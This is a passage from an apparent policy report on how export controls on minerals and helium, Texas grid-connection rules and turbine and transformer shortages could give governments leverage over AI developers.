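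A tonne of yttrium cost about 1.15 million dollars in Europe, some 125 times the Chinese price of 9,144 dollars. There was almost no gap before the licences. Rerouting evidently has limits when a supplier restricts exports to everyone, because no country then has a surplus to resell. However, the reports concern coatings for turbine blades in aircraft and gas power plants, and mention no chip factory that stopped for lack of yttrium.

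Japan faced the possibility of running out within months, but it could have stockpiled a year's supply cheaply at the low Chinese price. At the September 2025 rate, Japan would import 612 tonnes in a year, which would cost about 5.6 million dollars at 9,144 dollars a tonne. That is less than the price of two hundred accelerators at 30,000 dollars each.

### Japan's three chemicals

Japan's July 2019 export controls targeted chipmaking much more precisely. During a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan's trade ministry stopped giving companies general permission to ship three chemicals there. Exporters then needed a separate licence for each contract, and a review could take about 90 days.

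Two of the chemicals mattered for chipmaking. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating in which a lithography machine prints circuit patterns. The controls covered the types used with the newest machines. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, went mainly into flexible screens.

Farrell and Newman put Japan's share at 90 percent, but it varied widely by chemical. In early 2019 Japan supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's photoresist and polyimide imports but only about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had enough of the chemicals in stock to last between a few weeks and three months. They also had many unsold memory chips because demand was weak that year.

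Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in August, about five weeks after the controls began. Neither chipmaker reported losing production because of the controls. SK Hynix reduced output that year, but it blamed weak demand. The controls delayed supplies and created uncertainty but did not cause a lasting cutoff, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened if Japan had refused every licence.

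Of the chemicals Japan restricted, South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride fastest. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded production of the liquid form within months, and SK Materials began mass production of the gas in June 2020, less than a year after the controls began. By 2022 Japan supplied less than a tenth of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports, and Japanese producers had lost much of a valuable market because of their own government's controls.

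Photoresist was harder to replace because chipmakers need an exact formula and must test any new one on their production lines. Samsung obtained some from a plant in Belgium, but the Japanese company JSR partly owned that plant. The American company DuPont also invested in Korean production. Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022.

Tokyo lifted the controls in March 2023, nearly four years after imposing them. A new South Korean government had proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation, and the change of government explains the settlement better than a shortage of chemicals does.

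### Helium after the 2026 Iran war

The helium shortage tested chipmakers more severely because the supply stopped. In early March 2026, Iranian strikes halted production at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. Qatar had produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* (2026). Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers. They have no practical substitute for most of these uses.

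South Korea and Taiwan, the largest chipmaking countries outside China, depended heavily on Qatar for rare gases such as helium. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium there in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, 2026). Taiwan got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

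By late March some suppliers reported disruption from the helium shortage. The China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-equipment components, said it was already affecting production at his company and others, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Consultants warned that chipmakers might slow their lines or shut them down.

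#### Whether chip output fell

South Korea's monthly production statistics are the best check, since the country was so exposed. Chip output fell 10 percent in May, and the data ministry cited unusually high output the month before and changes in delivery schedules at factories close to full capacity as causes, rather than a delayed effect of the shortage, according to The Korea Times' *Industrial output down in May on chip volume adjustments* (2026). The finance ministry mentioned disrupted raw materials, but as part of the background to industrial output as a whole.

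Output rose 19.2 percent in September (The Korea Times, *Sept. industrial output growth hits 15-yr high on chips*, 2026) and fell 7.4 percent in October. Swings of this size also happened before the war. A Korean newspaper report, *반도체 생산 10% 급감…산업생산 두 달 연속 뒷걸음* (한, 2026), puts the fall in October 2025 at 23.8 percent and quotes an official who explained that rising chip prices reduce measured volume for technical reasons. The monthly figures therefore show no clear effect of the helium shortage.

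Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, also kept growing. It said in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term effect on its operations, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that TSMC's revenue was 16.2 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second, and that the company raised its forecast for annual growth to about 44 percent. Revenue can rise through prices alone, but growth this large would be unlikely if TSMC had suffered a serious loss of production.

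In November the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company shutting a plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had restricted its deliveries. The shortage raised costs and led to some rationing. It may also have reduced output at individual plants, which companies rarely disclose, but not by enough to show in the leading producers' figures.

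#### How chipmakers kept their supply

Chipmakers drew on stocks and found new suppliers. The United States supplied under 4 percent of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases in 2025 and almost 60 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊* (United Daily News, 2026). American helium exports had risen 70 percent since the start of the war, and the spot price had tripled, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*, a Vietnamese summary of CBS reporting.

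Chipmakers could afford to outbid other buyers for the helium still on sale, because it accounts for only a small part of a chip's cost. Many other users can delay a purchase, recycle more of the gas or do without it. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, so even after the loss of a third of supply, the remainder was more than three times what they needed.

Other governments reacted to the shortage by protecting their own users. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, 2026), and China temporarily banned helium exports in July. The US government, which had sold its helium reserve in 2024, classified helium as a critical material in October to give producers more access to federal financing.

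The loss of Qatar's helium gave the United States potential leverage. The United States produced about 43 percent of the world's helium in 2025, and without Qatar's third, its share would be around 64 percent. But Taiwan and South Korea use the gas to make chips for American companies, so withholding it would hurt Nvidia and its customers first.

### Ore, refineries and stockpiles

Control of minerals usually comes from refining them rather than from having the ore. For every mineral for which Akimitsu has reserve figures, reserves are less geographically concentrated than refining. China has almost half of the known reserves of rare earths, well below its share of mining or processing. Gallium has no reserve figure because it has no deposits of its own.

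Rare earths are hard to refine because they are chemically very similar. A plant has to pass them through a long series of tanks, each of which separates them only slightly, and dispose of acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. Gallium needs an extra extraction line at an alumina refinery.

The time needed to replace Chinese supply therefore depends on which plants already exist. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a plan to extract gallium at an Alcoa refinery in Western Australia. The planned output was up to 100 tonnes a year, about five times American consumption, with production starting at the end of 2026. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium at its existing plant in Malaysia in 2028, about three years after China introduced the licences. A completely new refinery would normally take longer because it also needs a site and permits.

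Stockpiles can cover much of that time. At 1,000 dollars a kilogram, well above the price before the controls, three years of American gallium consumption would cost about 60 million dollars, while a large data centre costs billions. A government or a group of companies could remove most of the threat for a small fraction of what AI developers spend on chips, as long as it bought the gallium before the cutoff.

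Gallium and yttrium oxide can sit in a warehouse for years, but many photoresists last only months, and liquid helium keeps in its containers for only about 45 days before it starts to boil off. Buyers can't stockpile perishable inputs for long, so a country's threat to withhold them stays effective longer than a threat to withhold a metal. A licensing authority can also slow metal stockpiling by approving only what buyers need for current production.

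Companies often keep such stocks too small, because each pays the full cost of storage against a shortage that may never come, and may expect its government to step in if one does. The prices of 2026 have presumably made that risk look less attractive.

### Other industries that need the same materials

A general ban on rare earths disrupts car factories before it disrupts AI developers. After China introduced export licences in April 2025, Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week and Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan because parts were missing. No frontier AI developer reported a comparable loss. Gallium goes into radar, phones and chargers as well as data centres, and weapons makers also use the metals.

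Broad harm can help put pressure on a government. As in the model by Clayton and colleagues, the losses of carmakers and weapons suppliers add to the pressure for a settlement. This fits the outcome in Busan, where the American government, rather than any AI company, made concessions to China. Broad harm also makes a full cutoff more likely to provoke retaliation, as Trump's threats in October 2025 showed.

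Setting terms for AI developers would require a much narrower measure. China already distinguishes between users to some extent, since it suspended its civilian ban but kept its ban on sales for American military purposes. The October rules would also have distinguished between chip generations, but their 14-nanometre threshold includes the processors in recent phones and laptops as well as accelerators, and TSMC makes all of them.

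AI developers usually buy finished servers, several steps removed from the refinery. If Beijing wanted to set terms on how a developer trains or tests models, it would face the same problem as Seoul with memory, but with more companies in between. Chinese officials could use the information on end users that exporters must provide to refuse licences to suppliers of named AI companies. None of the measures in the table attaches terms of this kind.

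## Grid connections and electricity contracts in Texas

A data centre needs electricity at a fixed site for as long as it runs. American buyers got around China's antimony ban through Thailand and Mexico, but a developer cannot connect to the grid without official approval. State and local governments, which have no say over the supply of chips or metals, may therefore have leverage over AI developers. In August 2026 the governor of Texas used this leverage to stop large new data centres from joining the grid. Developers then disclosed information that most of them had previously withheld. But the pause concerned power, water and ownership, and it did not apply to sites that generate their own electricity.

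### From a request to a working connection

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so it often needs new power lines and transformers. The developer first sends an interconnection request to the utility that owns the local wires, giving the site's location and expected demand. Engineers simulate which lines the new load would strain and whether the grid would stay stable. The developer then signs an agreement, puts up money for the upgrades and waits for the utility to build them. Finally, the grid operator gives permission to energise the site (switch it on).

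Requests to connect to the grid wait in a queue because one campus may take capacity that another needs. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had a process designed for 40 to 50 projects. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. In 2026 it decided to study large users together rather than individually, beginning with a group called Batch Zero.

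In Texas, private companies set the price of energy in supply contracts, and the state regulates only the charges for the wires, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov.-elect Gina Hinojosa promised to freeze electric rates. Can she follow through?* (2026). High prices are unlikely to deter AI developers, so permission to connect gives the state more leverage.

Connections also differ in how dependable the supply is. With firm service, the operator plans to meet the customer's full demand and cuts the supply only in an emergency. With interruptible service, the operator can cut the supply more often under agreed conditions, and in return the customer usually connects sooner or pays less. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has ordered PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, to offer both kinds to data centres beside power plants, according to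 National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). For example, a 300-megawatt data centre next to a 200-megawatt plant could buy firm service for only 100 megawatts. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to shut down 200 megawatts of computing or start its backup generators.

Several authorities can refuse, delay or set terms along the way.

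| Authority | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Public Utility Commission of Texas | Rules for connecting large users, charges for the wires, some deals between data centres and existing power plants |
| ERCOT | Grid studies, permission to energise, cuts in an emergency |
| Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) | Air permits for generators, stormwater permits for building sites |
| FERC | Transmission and wholesale power in most other states |
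| Local councils and voters | Land use, local tax incentives and, in some places, a cap on power demand |

The ERCOT grid lies outside FERC's authority over wholesale sales, transmission and interconnection, as Mondaq's *Texas and ERCOT the Structural Advantage for Data Center Power* points out. Texas can therefore decide alone on matters where most states share authority with the federal government.

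### Senate Bill 6

Texas tightened its rules for large electricity users in 2025 with *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6), which passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 0. The bill covers new or expanded connections where demand at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts, and the Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold if necessary. The connection rules depend on the amount of electricity demand, so they apply to a steelworks as well as to an AI campus.

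Applicants must pay at least 100,000 dollars for the first study, prove that they control the site and commit money towards transmission lines. They must also tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to withdraw this one. The law does not require them to disclose requests in other states, so a developer choosing between Texas and New Mexico could apply in both without telling the Texas utility.

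In an emergency, ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. It can then have the utility order large sites with enough backup generation to carry at least half their load to run their generators or reduce demand. If the shortage is severe enough that utilities must black out customers, they must be able to cut off large users too. Sites that connect after 2025 need any equipment for this in place before they connect, though the law exempts critical industrial users and some gas facilities. ERCOT will also pay large users who volunteer to reduce demand at a day's notice.

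Separate rules apply when a new large user wants power directly from an existing power plant. Such a deal can take away electricity that other customers relied on, even though the data centre appears to supply itself. ERCOT has 120 days to study the deal, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead. Conditions must serve grid reliability and can require the data centre to reduce its demand at certain times. The commission must review open-ended conditions at least every five years. A plant that registered together with its data centre from the start does not need this approval, which favours developers who build new generation.

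### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centres seeking a connection and to delay their connections until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists the information each project had to provide, including its tax breaks, power and water use, cooling technology, on-site generation, measures to protect neighbours, and who owns and controls it. Nothing on the list concerns what the computers would be used for. Projects that failed to comply would not get a connection.

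ERCOT applied the order more narrowly than the governor's wording suggested. According to the plan it presented to the commission on 20 August, it stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to energise (ERCOT, 2026). Other large users could still connect, as could data centres of 25 to 75 megawatts, although these data centres had to answer questions for the audit. ERCOT also postponed the sorting of projects for Batch Zero. It did not yet know whether the delay would affect the study's results, due in April 2027.

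The pause affected 17 sites that had completed every other ERCOT step and expected to connect by the end of 2026. Their plans would bring their combined peak demand to 6,608 megawatts over five years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the six finished buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, account for 618 megawatts, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

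#### The 474-gigawatt queue

Abbott justified the audit by citing the size of the queue. ERCOT had more than 1,800 projects waiting and requests for about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of that for data centres, compared with the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

Developers will never build most of the 474 gigawatts of projects in the queue. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". An application costs little compared with a data centre, and a developer can file several for one project and keep the site that gets power first. The 17 sites awaiting final permission represent 1.4 percent of the 474 gigawatts. The state has less power than the size of the queue suggests, because refusing a project has no effect if its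 developer was going to abandon it anyway.

#### What the audit obtained

The clearest effect of the pause was on disclosure. The commission had previously asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that by 5 November ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of the 465 projects in its review. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, and ERCOT went through the utilities, but the response rate rose from 7 to 93 percent once developers could lose their connection for not replying. This is good evidence that making access to electricity conditional works, at least for obtaining information that developers can easily supply.

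#### From the pause to a new governor

Projects with their own power did not need ERCOT's permission, and neither did data centres in parts of Texas outside its territory, such as El Paso. On 21 September Abbott also asked TCEQ to stop issuing environmental permits for data centres. This partly closed the gap for projects with their own power, because a gas-fired generator needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid.

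TCEQ did not enforce this pause very strictly. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, reported that within days of the letter, TCEQ had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary denied that TCEQ had approved any permits. TCEQ resumed normal reviews on 16 November because ERCOT had finished collecting information, although it had not published its findings. The first permit after that apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase.

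ERCOT's own pause was to last until it had verified which projects qualified for Batch Zero. It planned to file its verification report on 10 December, along with a report on community impacts, and the commission planned to discuss both a week later. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passed stricter laws. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

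Hinojosa has said she doubts she can stop projects that already have approval, according to the Energy News Beat newsletter *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Abbott appointed every current member of the utility commission, so Hinojosa may also need their cooperation. She may find support in the legislature, where a majority of senators already back a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid rules and tax breaks. The bill would take effect in September 2027.

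### Minimum payments, federal orders and local votes

Some utilities discourage speculative requests by charging developers for power they reserve but don't use. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio under which new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 200 megawatts and uses only 80 still pays for 170. AEP Ohio later reported that its queue had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Such tariffs protect other customers from paying for unused lines, but they give the state little influence over a well-funded AI developer, which can afford to pay.

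Federal policy has so far aimed mainly to make grid connections faster and fairer. In October 2025, the US Energy Department asked FERC for a national rule on large users. In June 2026, FERC instead told the regional grid operators to write their own policies, according to *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026). Its orders define a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 megawatts on a high-voltage line (National Law Review, *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). Operators must show that their rules handle such customers well or propose new ones, including rules on who pays for grid upgrades.

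PJM first tried to tighten its terms by seeking the power to cut electricity to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November PJM had proposed a less contentious change, a single one-year review for new power plants and large users together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

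Local voters went much further on 3 November 2026, when they decided 41 measures on data centres in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures cap power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not a campus for frontier AI. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright with more than three-quarters of the vote, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

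State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so these votes mostly affect later ones. Lawyers writing in National Law Review say approved sites are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. The restrictions may therefore strengthen the AI companies that secured their sites early, and a government trying to slow frontier AI through local limits could hold back newcomers more than the leaders.

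### What power records reveal about training

Electricity records could help a government find large training sites. Each application gives a location and a power demand, which limits how many accelerators the site can run. An Nvidia H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts if its share of the server and cooling is included, so 75 megawatts can support

75,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 50,000 accelerators.

By coincidence, this is about the size of computing cluster that developers had to report under President Biden's executive order, since revoked. The table uses the same assumption for the other thresholds. Each newer accelerator draws more power, so a site would hold fewer of them but could do more computing.

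| Measure | Threshold | H200-type accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 6 | 75 megawatts | 50,000 |
| FERC's definition of a large user | 50 megawatts | 33,000 |
| ERCOT's community-impact questions | 25 megawatts | 17,000 |
| Ohio tariff and typical local caps | 25 megawatts | 17,000 |

ERCOT's audit also collects the name of the customer, which satellite images cannot provide. For some categories of project, the developer must declare that it has a customer for the site or will use the power itself. ERCOT can ask to see the contract and ownership documents, and can inspect some sites. If a frontier AI developer rents a campus through a little-known building company, these documents could reveal the connection.

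However, few people can see these records. Senate Bill 6 makes sensitive information about individual customers confidential, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* notes that it shields project data from the state's public information law. An agency that wanted to monitor AI would need a legal right to the records, and would then have to check them. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models of the electrical behaviour of customers' sites, and only about 18 percent were acceptable the first time.

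After a site connects, its meter shows how much electricity it uses. Detailed readings might also suggest whether it is training models or serving users. In a big training run, thousands of accelerators calculate and exchange results in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. Power demand from serving chatbot users follows the time of day more closely. But batteries can smooth out the fluctuations, and many campuses do both kinds of work. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for users.

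Meter data are more useful for finding sites to investigate than for proving that training is taking place. A developer could divide a training run among several sites below 25 megawatts, although fast links between them would be expensive. Sites that never connect to the grid would not appear in ERCOT's records, so an inspector would have to find them through air permits, gas pipelines or satellite images.

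### Cutting power to training alone

Texas law does not distinguish AI training from other computing. Senate Bill 6 classifies electricity users mainly by size. During the pause, ERCOT separated data centres and cryptocurrency mines from factories, but it treated data centres that train frontier models the same as those that store photographs.

An order to reduce demand specifies an amount of power, and the developer decides which machines to turn off. It would presumably keep running the work it values most, which might well be its newest training run. Interruptions also do fairly little harm to training, because the developer can save a partly trained model and resume later. Cuts totalling 48 hours in a year would stop a training run for only about half a percent of the time, and a site with enough backup generation might lose no time.

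ERCOT's newer rules for large users include registration, dispatch requirements and limits on how fast demand can change, according to Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections* (2026). These limits affect training more than most computing because training's demand fluctuates sharply. They might force a developer to install batteries or adjust its software, but they would not make it train less.

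To restrict training alone, a regulator could require a separate electricity meter for the buildings where it takes place, or access to the operator's records of computing jobs. Operators could easily evade separate metering by moving the work to another building. Checking the records would be much more reliable, but this would mean inspecting the computing itself and would depend little on the electricity system.

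### Terms about AI conduct

Neither the Texas measures nor the federal orders described above set terms on how a developer trains, tests or releases its models. The reported local measures concern power, land, water, incentives and public consent. However, officials do use electricity to pursue aims unrelated to the grid. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa wants data-centre companies to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements. A requirement for safety testing would be no less relevant to the grid's needs than a requirement for union labour, but it would need a similar change in the law.

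The existing law offers little basis for such a requirement. Senate Bill 6 directs the commission to support business, avoid the cost of unused infrastructure and keep the grid reliable. A developer refused a connection because of its testing practices could reasonably argue in court that the commission had exceeded these purposes. In states under its authority, FERC might well also object to a plan that singled out AI developers, because in its October decision against PJM it saw discrimination in a plan that singled out large users without matching generation.

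The Texas legislature could give the commission new powers. The easiest option would be to add one declaration to those that developers already submit. For instance, the customer could declare that it has reported its largest training runs to a competent agency, and ERCOT could ask for that agency's certificate. ERCOT already asks about building permits without having to judge them, and it would not have to understand AI to ask for this certificate.

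A legislature willing to do this could also regulate AI developers directly and fine those that disobey. Withholding a grid connection has the advantage of stopping a new campus before it starts, rather than punishing a violation afterwards. The grid might also be a state's most practical source of leverage over a developer that builds data centres there but has its headquarters elsewhere.

The threat of withholding power is harder to use once a site is running. The equipment that lets utilities cut off large users in a blackout could in principle also cut off a developer that breaks its terms. But the law provides for these cuts only in grid emergencies, and a sudden disconnection would also hurt the hospitals, banks and others that use the same data centre for ordinary computing.

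### Leaving Texas or leaving the grid

Texas is important to AI developers but not indispensable. About a quarter of planned AI construction in the United States is in the state, according to CNN figures that Bickerton cites. ERCOT controls a smaller share, because some of those sites lie outside its territory or generate their own power. A developer with projects in several states could continue elsewhere while Texas delayed one of them, though it would face delays there too if it had not already joined another grid-connection queue.

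Other states are becoming less welcoming too. New York has a statewide moratorium, and Oregon has paused certain permits. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators there are considering a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, an idea that colleagues had called "dead on arrival" in July. New Mexico is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. If several big states adopted the same terms, developers would have far fewer places to build. But so far each state is responding to its own voters, and states that want the investment have a reason not to adopt those terms.

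An American developer can also build abroad, but it would need another government's approval and might need an American licence for its chips. Building abroad is therefore a poor way to avoid federal terms, though it could still let a developer avoid a state's terms.

The evidence so far suggests that developers are more likely to bypass the grid than to leave Texas. Kern finds that projects under construction tend to have a customer and their own power supply, and mentions a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene came online around 1 November, during ERCOT's pause, although Oracle has not confirmed this. The buildings may already have had permission or used power generated on site. For developers still waiting, generating their own power depends on how soon they can get gas turbines and other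 equipment.

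## Gas turbines and transformers

A developer that generates its own power doesn't need the grid operator's permission, but it does need equipment that manufacturers have largely sold years ahead. A new large gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. The wait slows utilities as well as AI developers, and no government seems to have used it to set terms for AI. Near Memphis, xAI avoided the wait by installing small turbines on trailers, and air permits have since caused the company more trouble than turbine supply has.

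### What a gigawatt site needs

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. The largest models produce several hundred megawatts each, so two or three could run a one-gigawatt campus. A developer that can't get those can line up many smaller ones. At about 18.3 megawatts each, the average at xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, a gigawatt takes

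1,000 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 55 turbines,

or about 61 if a tenth of them are out of service at any time. The grid covers a breakdown with hundreds of other power plants, whereas an isolated site has to buy its own spares. Reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine does, are usually smaller still.

Transformers change the voltage. The energy lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, and at ten times the voltage the same power needs a tenth of the current, so the loss falls to a hundredth. Power therefore travels long distances at very high voltage, and a series of transformers lowers the voltage for the servers. A site with its own power plant next door may not need the largest transformers, but it still needs smaller ones, as well as switchgear (the switches, circuit breakers and fuses that isolate a fault) and batteries. The batteries matter more off the grid, because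 a small plant is less able to absorb the sudden swings in demand that training causes.

Large turbines have the longest waits. The research firm Wood Mackenzie puts the average at almost five years from order to delivery, up from about two in 2021. *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives two to four years for large turbines and one to three for engines and large transformers. Knowledge at Wharton estimates about two and a half years for a large transformer. High-voltage cables and switchgear are also delayed, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

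### RAND's vulnerability scores

The most detailed study of this equipment is RAND's *Evaluating AI Energy Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (June 2026). It lists 220 components, 113 for power plants and transmission on the grid and 107 for the data centre's own site. It then scores the critical ones on supplier concentration, the number of importers, swings in trade and signs of falling imports.

The study summarised in RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found generating equipment more vulnerable than transmission equipment. The summary lists gas and steam turbines, wind and solar parts and batteries among the most vulnerable items for generation, conductors, large transformers and circuit breakers for transmission, and cables and switchboards for the data centre's own site. A developer that leaves the grid avoids the connection queue but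 not the equipment shortage, because it still needs many of the same parts.

RAND also modelled what supply disruptions could do by 2030. Those affecting equipment on the grid side could reduce available net capacity by 7 to 31 percent, and those affecting batteries on customers' sites could reduce effective capacity there by about 8 percent. In RAND's *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (2026), an April study, the expected net additions by 2030 are 33 gigawatts on the grid side and 49 on customers' sites. If the percentages apply to those totals, the losses would be

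The results are about 2 to 10 gigawatts on the grid side (33 × 0.07 to 33 × 0.31) and about 4 gigawatts on customers' sites (49 × 0.08).

Losing ten gigawatts would be serious, because that is as much power as ten very large campuses use. But the 49 gigawatts come from customers' solar panels and batteries, which free up grid power for others. Neither percentage measures how a turbine shortage would affect an AI campus that burns its own gas.

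The scores are also a weak guide to leverage because they rely on import data, which leave out turbines that American factories make for American buyers. In *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, a later paper for the US Energy Department, Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo describe such indicators as a way to choose components for closer study, not as proof of a shortage. A single foreign supplier provided more than 95 percent of American imports of nuclear reactors, of hydraulic turbines and of equipment for production wells in 2025, they found, but an AI developer that needs power quickly can do without all three.

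### Three turbine makers and a wider field for transformers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power together supply more than 75 percent of the gas projects under construction, according to RMI, an American energy institute. Three companies with 75 percent between them give an HHI of at least

3 × 25² = 1,875,

just above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The true score could be a good deal higher if one of them dominates. GE Vernova is American and makes large turbines in South Carolina and France. Siemens Energy makes them mainly in Germany, and Mitsubishi Power mainly in Japan. No country controls the supply alone, though the three makers' home governments could restrict most of it if they acted together.

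GE Vernova expected to end 2026 with at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract, more than the record demand on the Texas grid. Its order backlog reached 197 billion dollars in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). That is about four years of revenue at the 2026 rate, although part of the backlog is for servicing. According to *KI-Stromhunger*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the company's finance chief attributed rising profit margins partly to good prices and "disciplined" acceptance of orders. GE Vernova can therefore choose its customers to some extent, as the memory makers can.

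The company has claimed that turbines "aren't gating" the growth of AI. In *the equipment wall*, the newsletter writer aroko thinks the company is playing down the problem, since it has sold its production slots for large turbines through 2028 and most of those through 2030. Both views may be partly right. Wealthy AI developers can pay for early delivery or use other machines, while a utility that needs a large, efficient plant has to wait.

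The shortage should ease eventually. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as factories expand, but little effect on new power supply until 2030 or later. Makers of certain parts also need to expand, especially those that produce rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest part of the turbine. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) points out that the blades' coatings also use yttrium, for which the United States relies on China.

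More companies make transformers than gas turbines, but the United States depends heavily on imports for the largest transformers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) says that the country lacks the capacity to make extra-high-voltage transformers, and that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems. In on-site power, China is therefore much stronger in batteries than in gas turbines.

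New factories will reduce American dependence on imports. Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, is building a plant in Virginia, due in 2028, and Siemens Energy and Eaton plan to start production in the Carolinas in 2027. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide, forecasts that supply will catch up with demand between 2028 and 2030. GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a live conductor through a transformer's metal casing. Trench's parts are in most of the world's high-voltage direct-current lines. A supplier of such parts could delay many transformer makers at once, though Trench's share of the bushing market is not public.

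### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, first used gas turbines on this scale at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. In June 2025 lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP said the company had run at least 35 there without air permits. Despite claims that half of them were leaving, a flight over the site on 15 June found 26, including three new ones, according to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits*. Their total output had hardly changed.

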